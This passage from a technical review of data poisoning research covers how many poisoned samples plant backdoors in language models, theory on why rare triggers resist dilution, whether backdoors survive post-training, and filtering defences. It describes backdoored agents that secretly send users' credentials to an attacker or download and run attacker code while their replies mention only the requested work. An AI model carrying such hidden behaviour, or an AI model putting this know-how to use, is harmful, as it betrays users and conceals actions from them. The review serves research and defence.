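According to this formula, an attacker who wants 80 per cent success needs about 30 poison samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they measured, so this one can't support predictions far outside that range.

They got much the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service to switch into German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poison samples to pass 80 per cent success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a far larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of samples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20.

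For every poison sample in the Llama experiment, the training set also contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered by a refusal. Souly and colleagues multiplied the number of harmless requests by a hundred, but these teach the model little about how to answer harmful ones. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data don't dilute the poison. It doesn't test whether a hundred times as many refusals would.

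In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the two quantities separately for a more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. Once the system date meets a certain condition, the poisoned model issues the command the user asked for and another that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentions only the requested work.

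The 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poison samples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it fired on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poison samples installed it, even though 750 samples made up 49 per cent of the smallest dataset. Installation became common from about 1,000 poison samples. Chance played a large part near that boundary. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

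The share of poison instead affected how often the backdoor fired without the trigger. When poison samples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed it on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When poison samples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A model needs clean examples to learn when not to misbehave, and a web-sized corpus would still contain plenty of them after an attacker planted a few hundred documents.

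| Backdoor | Training stage and model | Clean data | Poison samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | About 30 to 34 for 80% success (fitted) |
| Switch to German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
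| Hidden command | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | 795 to 3,181 examples | 750 to 1,000 for 90% success |

The last column varies by a factor of more than 20, so 250 is not a general constant. More complex behaviours may need more poison, but the experiments also differ in learning rate, success threshold and how much of the network is trained. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and their sweep covers a single model and a fourfold range of clean data. It is good evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, but it doesn't test model size.

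### General damage follows the share

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything faces a different relationship between poison and effect, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured directly. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, added various shares of poison, and compared each model with a clean one of the same design and length of training. Their outcome is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

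$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\mathrm{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}-1\;\approx\;C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of poison tokens. The damage roughly follows a power of the share. The exponent $a$ isn't a whole number, and both $a$ and the factor $C$ change with model size and in the course of training.

If an attacker keeps the same 250 documents while the corpus grows 20-fold, her share falls to a twentieth of what it was. The damage also falls to a twentieth if $a$ is 1, to one fifty-fourth if $a$ is 4/3, and to one four-hundredth if $a$ is 2. With any of these exponents, she needs 20 times as many documents to restore the original damage, so the dilution argument works for this kind of attack.

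The calculation holds $C$ and $a$ fixed, though Halder and colleagues found that both increase with model size when each model trains for its recommended length. A larger $C$ makes a big model more sensitive to a given share of poisoned data, while a larger $a$ makes the damage fall faster as that share shrinks. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares than researchers who plant backdoors, so applying the law to 0.00016 per cent means extrapolating far beyond their data.

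They also did not try to do as much damage as possible. Their poison was meant to make the model produce gibberish or switch into French after a trigger, so the harm to ordinary text was a side effect. In image classifiers, poison optimised for general damage did far more harm than crude poison, and the same might be true of language models.

### Why the exponent ought to be two

Halder and colleagues found the fractional exponent surprising, because a simple argument predicts exactly 2. In a model with one parameter $\theta$, a clean loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a poison loss of $(\theta-1)^2/2$, clean data alone put the minimum at $\theta=0$. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data is poison, training minimises the weighted average of the two losses, and the minimum moves to $\theta=\epsilon$. The clean loss there is $\epsilon^2/2$, so doubling the share of poison quadruples the damage.

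Their proof extends this to any number of parameters. The training loss is

$$L_\epsilon(\theta)=(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\mathcal P}(\theta)+\epsilon\,L_{\mathcal Q}(\theta),$$

with $L_{\mathcal P}$ for clean data and $L_{\mathcal Q}$ for poison. At the clean optimum $\theta_0$ the gradient of $L_{\mathcal P}$ is zero, but the poison contributes a gradient $\epsilon g$. To cancel it, the parameters have to move by

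$$\theta_\epsilon-\theta_0=-\epsilon\,H^{-1}g+O(\epsilon^2),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the clean loss, the same matrix that makes bilevel attacks expensive. The test loss is also flat at $\theta_0$, so a small movement has no effect on it to first order. What remains is the curvature term,

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\;g^{\top}H^{-1}\,G\,H^{-1}g ,$$

where $G$ is the Hessian of the test loss. For small damage, the relative rise in perplexity is nearly equal to the rise in loss, so it has the same exponent. The proof requires that the losses are analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly near $\theta_0$, and that both curve upward in every direction there.

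Real training violates some of these conditions. If the developer stops training before the model reaches the optimum, the test loss still has a nonzero slope, so the poison has a first-order effect and the exponent can be 1. But that is still a whole number, and a fractional exponent requires something that a power series can't describe.

The mechanism that Halder and colleagues propose is a cutoff that depends on the amount of poison. Gradient descent quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply and barely moves along the flat ones, so the length of training, $T$, determines which directions the model has learned. If the flat directions range over many scales, the clean error that remains falls as $T^{-\beta}$. Meanwhile the poison's influence grows as $\epsilon T^{\gamma}$, because the clean data put up little resistance along flat directions. The two are equal when $T$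 is proportional to $\epsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Each is then proportional to $\epsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and the damage goes with the square:

$$\Delta\;\propto\;\epsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)} .$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, for example, the exponent is 4/3. It approaches 2 as $\beta$ becomes very large.

The measured power law is better established than this explanation. The derivation requires longer training runs when the share of poison is smaller, but developers fix the length in advance. Halder and colleagues assume that their runs are about as long as the theory requires. They measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found the wide range of flat directions that the derivation requires. They describe the link to language models as a set of modelling hypotheses that later work has to establish.

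### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

Clean text can correct only what it touches. Suppose a model's score for an input with the trigger is $w-2$, where $-2$ comes from the ordinary content and $w$ is the weight on a feature that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins when the score is positive. The model trains on one example at a time with logistic loss and step size $\eta$. On a clean example the feature is 0, so the step leaves $w$ unchanged. A poison sample raises it by

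$$\frac{\eta}{1+e^{\,w-2}} .$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $w$ starting at zero, the attacker needs about 290 poison samples, whether the training set has a million clean examples or a billion. With $\eta=0.04$ she needs about 70, which resembles the effect of the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo. If the feature also occurred in clean text, each occurrence there would push $w$ back, and the poison's share of the training data would matter again.

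This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the experiments or the theory papers. It exaggerates the separation, because a network's parameters serve many purposes at once and training on clean text changes them all slightly. But three theoretical studies from 2026 support parts of the explanation.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers and asked in which direction a trigger of fixed size is most effective. For squared loss they prove that the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the variance along the trigger is $s^2$, the weight the classifier learns there increases with

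$$\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau s^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation and $\tau$ is a positive constant. In a low-variance direction the classifier gets little signal from clean data that could resist the poison. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 that separates two classes of CIFAR-10. Their experiments kept the poison at 5 per cent, so they didn't test dilution. The extension to language is an inference. A string that never occurs in clean text is like a direction without any variance, where nothing but regularisation opposes the poison.

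The second study, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), compares models that learn their own features with models that don't. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of the examples in one class and changes their labels. As $\pi$ shrinks, the strength she needs grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a linear classifier, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a single neuron with a quadratic term aligned to the trigger, which stands in for a network that learns features. If the share falls 20-fold, the trigger must be 4.5 times stronger for the linear classifier and 2.1 times stronger for the neuron. Small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same ordering.

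Seddik and Seddik call their result consistent with a near-constant count of poisoned examples, but they don't derive one. They minimise an average loss over an infinite population, where poison can be measured only as a share. With a trigger of fixed strength, their attack would still fail at a small enough share. Their results for the linear classifier do show, within a single model, why backdoors and general damage behave differently. When the poisoned share $\pi$ is small, the attack success rate rises in proportion to $\pi$, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. Diluting the poison 20-fold therefore reduces the backdoor's effect 20-fold and the change in clean accuracy 400-fold.

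Halder and colleagues also solved a regression problem that comes closest to capturing the idea that some parts of a model receive very little clean data. The problem has many coordinates, and each example gives information about only one of them. If clean examples are plentiful for every coordinate, they dilute the poison everywhere. If each coordinate gets only a few, a single poison sample can outweigh them, and a smaller poisoned share only reduces the number of coordinates affected. In a case they simulated, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, so with scarce data a 20-fold dilution would reduce the damage by a factor of only 4.5. A trigger chosen for its rarity resembles a coordinate with hardly any clean examples, though Halder and colleagues don't make this comparison.

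An older theory seems to imply the opposite. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which states that if even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, then the most poison samples any learner can tolerate in a training set of $N$ examples is on the order of $N/n$. They proved this for several simple problems. The tolerable number grows with $N$, as in the dilution argument.

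The conjecture is compatible with the experiments because it allows for learners designed to resist poison. A developer could split the data into many parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote, so that one poison sample could corrupt only one vote. Ordinary pretraining feeds all the data into a single model. Suppose a million documents are enough to learn some task. Under the conjecture, a corpus of a billion documents could then tolerate on the order of 1,000 poison documents, and one of 20 billion on the order of 20,000, while the attack of Souly and colleagues needed no more than 250 at any size. If this reading is right, the constant count results from the way developers train and need not hold under every defence. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues wrote three years before the pretraining experiments.

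The ratio $N/n$ also suggests that rare knowledge is easy to poison. If only one document in ten million is relevant to a question, $n$ is at least about ten million, so even a model trained on a billion documents can tolerate only about a hundred that give the wrong answer.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow. They argue that a larger corpus offers more places to plant documents, while the number required stays nearly the same. This conclusion depends on whether the planted documents end up in the corpus. Whether size itself makes a model more susceptible is a separate question.

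There is some evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues found this in 2024, according to Souly and colleagues, who think their own results agree. Their larger models were trained on more clean text and were just as easy to poison as the smaller ones, so if extra clean text weakens an attack even slightly, the larger models' size must make up the difference. But the results would look the same if neither size nor clean text had any effect.

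Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One version responds to a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other responds to an ordinary kind of file path that may already exist on the victim's machine. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

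| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The success rates look high because they count the best of 32 attempts. An average success rate of 8 per cent per attempt could produce the 92.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The trend with size would also appear under a stricter measure, since the corresponding minimum rates per attempt are 0.4, 2.3 and 8 per cent.

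All three models trained on the same text and the same amount of poison, so the difference comes from their size. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how size and dilution work against each other when the corpus grows with the model. The smallest model may also have done badly because it is worse at producing any exact command, harmful or not.

None of these pretraining runs used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 38 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues used, and 250 of their poisoned documents would make up about one token in 24 million. Their experiments cover a roughly 40-fold range of corpus sizes, so a prediction for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens extrapolates by about another factor of 40.

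The behaviours also differ. Gibberish is a simple collapse of the model's output, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Hu and colleagues report some attack success on their 4-billion-parameter model when poison made up 0.0005 per cent of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in every model contained slightly fewer tokens. Some success in single runs is a much weaker result than reliable success, which suggests that 250 documents would not be enough to plant Hu and colleagues' behaviour reliably.

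### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an attack persistent if it still works after changes such as further fine-tuning on clean data. An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs a persistent attack, because developers train a model further before the public uses it.

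Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakens backdoors slowly. After they had trained Pythia to switch into German when triggered, they continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean text, and the attack success rate declined. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In another run, five batches of poison near the end of pretraining left a backdoor that was still partly effective when training finished. That model at first also reacted to phrases resembling the trigger, but mostly stopped doing so during the clean steps. Some clean training after the poison can therefore help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice.

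Fine-tuning did more to weaken the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. They say they do not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because none of their backdoors went through realistic post-training.

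Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived, but most of those that unlock harmful answers did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they had planted the backdoors after pretraining.

Hu and colleagues then tested the whole training sequence by poisoning only the pretraining text and following it with three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 per cent after the three stages. It was low before the first stage because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands,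 so in this case clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective.

Checks on clean inputs revealed almost nothing, because poisoned models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts without the trigger and, after pretraining, scored within one point of clean models on standard benchmarks. Documents that state the rule in ordinary prose usually worked much better as poison than imitation transcripts of an agent following it.

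These results may differ from those of Souly and colleagues because the further training taught different things. The simulated safety training taught the opposite of the planted behaviour by rewarding English answers where the backdoor produces German. The post-training data of Hu and colleagues taught the model to use a computer without contradicting the rule about the trigger. This would fit the explanation of why clean text fails to dilute a trigger, but the experiments also differ in model, behaviour and amount of poison, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

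The largest of these differences is the amount of poison. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a near-constant number of documents, but did not put them through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues showed strong survival through post-training, though with an amount of poison that was still a fixed share of the corpus.

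## What the attacker must know about the target

The metagradient attack that cut a network's accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent required knowledge of the victim's whole training set and learning algorithm, while an attacker who plants 250 documents in a language model's training text needs neither. A success rate therefore means little unless we know what information the attacker had.

### The four parts of knowledge

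Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the pixels or other measurements that the model receives), the learning algorithm and the loss it minimises, and the parameters that training produces. A white-box attacker knows all four. Their black-box attacker knows only the features and can't submit inputs to the target model to observe its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

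Researchers don't use these labels consistently. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) calls an attacker black-box if she knows the learning algorithm but not the training set or the parameters. Demontis and colleagues' black-box attacker doesn't even know the type of classifier.

The fourth part, knowledge of the model's parameters, also means something different in poisoning than in evasion. When the attacker crafts her poison, the victim's final parameters don't exist yet, so she can know at most those of a clean model or of layers that the victim will reuse. For logistic regression, knowing a clean model's parameters adds nothing, because anyone with the data and the algorithm can compute them, but a neural network's parameters differ from run to run.

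The table classifies six of the attacks described so far by this scheme. It leaves out the features because pixels and text are rarely secret. Like the table, *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, describes gradient matching as requiring knowledge of the architecture and training procedure but not the resulting weights.

| Attack | Training data | Learning algorithm | Parameters |
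|---|---|---|---|
| Metagradient | All of it | All but the random seed | None |
| Gradient Cancelling | The clean training set | Architecture and loss | None of the victim's |
| Feature collision | Target and a base image | Which layers the victim reuses | Those of the reused layers |
| Gradient matching | The images she alters | Architecture and procedure | None of the victim's |
| BetaPoisoning | Similar images | None | None |
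| 250 documents | None | None | None |

### Details that the scheme leaves out

Two people with the same data and learning algorithm can still train different networks, because the random seed or the order of the examples may differ. The victim may also filter the data first, apply random crops and flips, or train the model further on other data.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found the effect of data order by accident. They gave an attacker full knowledge of a CIFAR-10 network and let her attack 100 targets. On her own copy of the network 78 attacks worked, but only 70 of those also worked on the victim. They traced the gap to their software, which did not always process the examples in the same order. Xu and colleagues' results with gradient matching also suggest that randomness in training affects whether an attack succeeds. About 24 per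 cent of their attacks succeeded against four to seven of the eight victims, which differed only in the random choices made during training.

Knowing the victim's data augmentation can help an attacker far more than knowing the data order. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, knowing that the victim used random crops and flips raised the attack's success rate by nearly 60 percentage points.

Later training stages are the hardest to know about, because the developer may not have planned them when the attacker poisons the data. Results on language models suggest that these stages weaken a backdoor most when they contradict the planted behaviour.

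An attacker can use computation to make up for some of this missing knowledge. MetaPoison, for example, uses many surrogate models so that its poison doesn't depend on one seed or one moment in training. This works for random details whose range the attacker knows, but it doesn't help with a training stage she has never thought of.

### Why poison transfers from one model to another

An attacker who can't see the target model trains a surrogate on her own data and crafts the poison against the surrogate. The poison transfers if it also works on the target. Demontis and colleagues explain when poison should transfer by approximating the loss as linear over the distance that a poison sample moves.

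Let $L$ be the target's loss on validation data and $\hat L$ the surrogate's. The attacker can move her poison sample by a distance of at most $r$, and she moves it in the direction that raises $\hat L$ fastest. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta L\;\approx\; r\,\frac{\langle \nabla_{x_p}\hat L,\;\nabla_{x_p}L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla_{x_p}\hat L\rVert}\;=\;r\,\lVert\nabla_{x_p}L\rVert\,\cos\varphi ,$$

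where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. With full knowledge the angle is zero and the rise is $r\lVert\nabla_{x_p}L\rVert$. At 60 degrees the attacker gets half of that and at 90 degrees nothing. Beyond 90 degrees her poison improves the victim's model.

Both gradients depend on the training process, so two classifiers can agree on almost every image and still respond differently to the same poison sample. A surrogate that imitates the target's predictions therefore isn't necessarily a good one. This cosine similarity also differs from the one used in gradient matching, which compares two gradients within a single network.

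The length of the target's gradient, $\lVert\nabla_{x_p}L\rVert$, doesn't depend on the surrogate. It tends to be larger for more complex models, meaning those that can fit their training data more closely. Regularisation makes a model less complex in this sense and shortens the gradient. The comparison holds only within one type of classifier, so a linear support vector machine with longer gradients than some neural network isn't necessarily easier to poison.

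Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity that doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the attacker collects a fresh dataset from the same source and trains her surrogate again. If the loss surface changes a lot, the peak that her poison sample had climbed may no longer be there, and it may not exist on the target either. They measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss at the poison sample over different training sets $\mathcal D$:

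$$V=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat L^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat L\big]^2 .$$

### How well the explanation holds up

The experiment used the MNIST digits 8 and 9, with 500 training images, up to 125 poison samples and ten random splits of the data. The surrogates were support vector machines with linear and radial basis function kernels, logistic regression and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The weakly regularised classifiers were easier to poison, as the theory predicts.

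Alignment predicted transfer well. It correlated with how similar the poison crafted on the surrogate was to poison crafted on the target, and with the share of the white-box damage that the transferred poison achieved. The best surrogates were mostly regularised about as strongly as the target. The variance of the surrogate's loss mattered much less than in evasion, and among the support vector machines, poison from higher-variance surrogates even transferred better.

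For some pairs of surrogate and target models, poison crafted on the surrogate did more damage than poison crafted on the target. The formula rules this out, but it assumes that the loss is linear. When the loss is nonlinear, the attacker's optimization can get stuck at a poor local maximum, which a smoother surrogate may help her avoid. White-box results are therefore not a strict upper limit on what an attacker can do, although defenders use them as one.

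These results don't show how well poison transfers between neural networks, because Demontis and colleagues had no efficient way to craft poison for general damage on a network and used networks only as targets. The networks resisted poison from strongly regularised linear surrogates fairly well, as did random forests, which combine many decision trees. The researchers suggest that the flexibility of these models protects them. On a second task, with training sets of only 300 photographs of faces, the main findings held, but poison from strongly and weakly regularised surrogates transferred about equally well.

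The attacker also can't measure the alignment, because that requires the target's gradient. The theory is therefore better for explaining why an attack transferred than for helping an attacker who knows little about the target predict whether one will.

### Varying one kind of knowledge at a time

Suciu and colleagues studied which gap in knowledge hinders the attacker most. Their framework, FAIL, is named for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three cover the four parts of the attacker's knowledge, with the parameters counted under the algorithm. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change, so it describes her control rather than her knowledge.

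They tested the framework with StingRay, their own targeted attack. The attacker picks genuine examples that resemble the target and already carry the label she wants. She changes each one slightly to make it more like the target, without changing its label. She then adds these examples to her surrogate's training data until the surrogate misclassifies the target or she reaches her budget.

One victim was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which had finished training on clean images and then trained further on batches that included poison. The other was Drebin, a linear support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. Drebin was trained from scratch and attacked 1,717 times. The last column of the table counts the attacks that worked on both the attacker's own model and the victim's, since an attacker would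 go ahead only after succeeding on her own.

| Victim | What the attacker lacks | Success on her own model, % | Success on the victim, % |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Image network | Nothing | 78 | 70 |
| | 39% of the pixels | 87 | 63 |
| | 66% of the pixels | 84 | 71 |
| | One hidden layer | 83 | 65 |
| | Half the width of the fully connected layers | 75 | 67 |
| | 30% of the training images | 73 | 68 |
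| Malware detector | Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| | 80% of the features | 79 | 3 |
| | 40% of the features | 77 | 12 |
| | The training algorithm | 42 | 33 |
| | The regularisation setting | 38 | 35 |
| | 90% of the training apps | 69 | 27 |

Hiding the features almost stopped the attack on the malware detector. The attacker would not have noticed the failure, because more than three quarters of her attacks appeared to succeed on her own model. Hiding the algorithm or its settings gave much less protection. Suciu and colleagues point out that security firms already keep some of their features secret, and they regard this as the most promising protection for a linear classifier. This defense is hardly available for photographs or ordinary text, because the raw input is public and the model learns its own features.

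For the image network, no missing piece of knowledge about the target made much difference to the attack. With 100 targets, a success rate near 70 per cent has a standard error of almost 5 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The test favoured the attacker, though, because the victim's network didn't start from random values and the attacker's surrogate networks closely resembled it.

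Full knowledge of the target isn't always enough. The StingRay attack succeeded only 6 per cent of the time against a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker knew everything about the system but could influence only the features that came from Twitter.

### When the victim trains differently

Optimised attacks on images can lose much of their effect when the victim's training differs from that used in the original experiments. Changing the optimiser and adding data augmentation cut the Convex Polytope attack's success rate from 88 to 19 per cent, and the metagradient attack did about 30 per cent less damage to a network without the smoothing changes.

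In the original experiments, the results of feature collision and Convex Polytope depended partly on which optimiser the victim used, even though neither attack's objective includes the optimiser. An attack's success can therefore depend on details of the victim's training that the attack doesn't take as input.

Recent backdoor attacks seem much less sensitive to the choice of surrogate. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) describes an attack that uses a surrogate to help choose which wrong classes the trigger should lead to. The CIFAR-10 victim stayed fixed while the surrogate varied across three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG16 and MobileNetV2) and two optimisers. The attack success rate stayed within 3.28 percentage points of the result with a matching surrogate, and in 18 of 25 configurations the difference was less than 1 point. The surrogate's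 details may matter so little because choosing a class is a much coarser decision than setting thousands of pixel values.

*Osmosis Distillation* (2026) reports that poison built on a ResNet-18 also works on models with quite different designs (DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt). The attack makes a model secretly learn a second task by hiding poison in a distilled dataset, a small synthetic set meant to replace a much larger one. The victim trains mainly on this dataset. An attacker who supplies most of the training data has less need to know the architecture than one who supplies 1 per cent, so this result is little evidence about attackers who supply only a small share.

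Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) claim in *Phantom Transfer* that their attack on language models works regardless of which model produced the poisoned data and which model trains on it. This result, like those on the two image backdoors, comes from the attack's designers. Schwarzschild and colleagues found their large losses by rebuilding several older attacks under common conditions, and a similar comparison of the newer attacks would be more convincing than separate reports of success.

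### Does knowing similar data count as limited knowledge?

BetaPoisoning uses neither the target model nor its training set. It is a black-box attack as Demontis and colleagues define the term, because they allow the attacker a surrogate dataset, ideally drawn from the same distribution as the victim's.

Researchers are generous to the attacker when they split CIFAR-10 in two and give her one half. Her images come from the same collection as the victim's, with the same resolution and labelling rules, so she knows almost everything about the victim's data except the particular examples.

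Against the malware detector, the attacker succeeded 27 per cent of the time with 8,514 apps from the victim's training set, and 21 per cent of the time with the same number of other apps from the same source. With the victim's full set of 85,148 apps, she succeeded 50 per cent of the time, so in this test the amount of data mattered more than whether it was the victim's own. StingRay relies on the victim's data containing the examples it copies, whereas BetaPoisoning uses only the general shape of a class. BetaPoisoning should therefore lose even less when the attacker's examples differ from the victim's.

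How easily an attacker can get similar data depends on the task. Anyone can collect photographs of ships and frogs, although they won't match CIFAR-10 exactly. To poison a bank's lending model, an attacker would need records of real applicants and the bank's decisions about them, which are probably as hard to get as the training set. BetaPoisoning therefore requires little knowledge of the model but fairly good knowledge of the task. The experiments don't show how quickly its effect fades as the attacker's images become less similar to the victim's.

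Narcissus, a backdoor attack that *SAGE* includes in its tests, relaxes this requirement. The attacker trains a surrogate model on a public dataset from a different distribution, plus examples of the target class, which is the class she wants the victim's model to predict. She then searches for a trigger that pushes any input strongly towards that class. *SAGE* describes the attack as requiring no knowledge of the victim's training set, though the attacker still needs examples of the target class.

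### Does precision cost knowledge?

The attacks so far suggest a trade-off in which carefully optimised poison depends on the details of training, while crude poison works without them. The fast attack on linear regression by Jagielski and colleagues is a good test of this because it comes close to optimised poison with very little information.

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of features. Jagielski and colleagues scaled all the features and the number to be predicted to lie between 0 and 1. They first worked out how an optimised attack behaves. Let $f_\theta$ be the poisoned model, $f_{\theta'}$ the clean one, and $W$ the average squared difference between their predictions on the $n$ training examples. Without regularisation, the derivative of $W$ with respect to the poison sample's response $y_p$ is

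$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_p}=\frac{2}{n}\big(f_\theta(x_p)-f_{\theta'}(x_p)\big).$$

If the poison has already pulled the prediction at $x_p$ upwards, the attacker gains by raising $y_p$ further. She keeps moving $y_p$ in the same direction until it reaches 0 or 1. The most effective feature values also lie near the corners of the permitted region.

The statistical attack skips to the end of this process. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws random points from a normal distribution with those values, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. She then queries the model at each point and assigns whichever extreme response is further from its prediction. She doesn't need the training set, the parameters or the exact type of regression, but she must be able to query the model, which the black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues can't do.

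On the house price data, the optimised attack took 337 seconds against ridge regression and 408 seconds against LASSO, a version of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. The statistical attack produced the same number of poison samples in about a tenth of a second. It usually did less damage, but it beat the best optimised attack by 11 per cent on loan data with LASSO and roughly matched it in two cases with ridge regression. Each test used 1,400 records, with poison making up 4 to 20 per cent of the training set.

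The statistical attack needs so little information because its key step relies on the fact that extreme points have the most influence on the fitted line in any linear regression. Backdoor attacks on language models may also be able to rely on a general property instead of knowledge of the particular model. If language models readily learn a rare cue that nothing in the clean text contradicts, the attacker doesn't need to know which model she is attacking.

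The number of poison samples needed on GPT-3.5-turbo depended strongly on the learning rate, so an attacker who doesn't know the rate has to plan for the worse case and may place 4.5 times as many as she needs. To use the file-path trigger of Hu and colleagues, the attacker has to guess which paths exist on the machines where people will use the agent.

The trade-off is clearest in attacks that lower a network's overall accuracy. Flipping labels requires no knowledge of the model but does almost no damage at small budgets. Nobody has found a general fact about networks that would let an attacker skip the calculation, as the corners do in regression. The metagradient attack also uses far more computation than flipping labels, however, so knowledge may not explain all of its advantage. Engstrom and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure how much of the damage would remain if the attacker had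 only similar images.

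## Poisoning data that is filtered or inspected

An attacker who knows the target still fails if the poison samples are removed before training. In most of the experiments so far, nobody inspected the data after the attack, but owners of real datasets usually do so in some way. People check labels, programs remove statistically unusual examples, and developers of language models discard most of the web text they collect.

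### What each inspection should catch

A person who checks each label against the image or text should notice flipped labels. She should also notice BetaPoisoning's samples, which look like typical images of one class but carry the label of another, and those of the simplest backdoor, such as images of dogs with stickers that are labeled as parrots. But she has no reason to reject a poisoned sample if its label is correct.

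Data sanitization usually relies on a statistical filter, which scores each example by how unusual it is and removes those with the highest scores. The score might be the distance from the class average, the share of similar examples with a different label, or the loss under a model trained on all the data. Such a filter should remove many examples with flipped labels, along with extreme points like the images that Gradient Cancelling produced when nothing limited their pixel values. It will have more trouble catching poison samples that differ from their class by less than ordinary images differ from one another.

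Developers curate web text to get readable text in the right language, without duplicates. Their rules on length, repetition and quality should remove a page of random tokens, but are unlikely to remove a fluent paragraph containing a false claim, since plenty of genuine web text looks the same.

### Clean-label poisons

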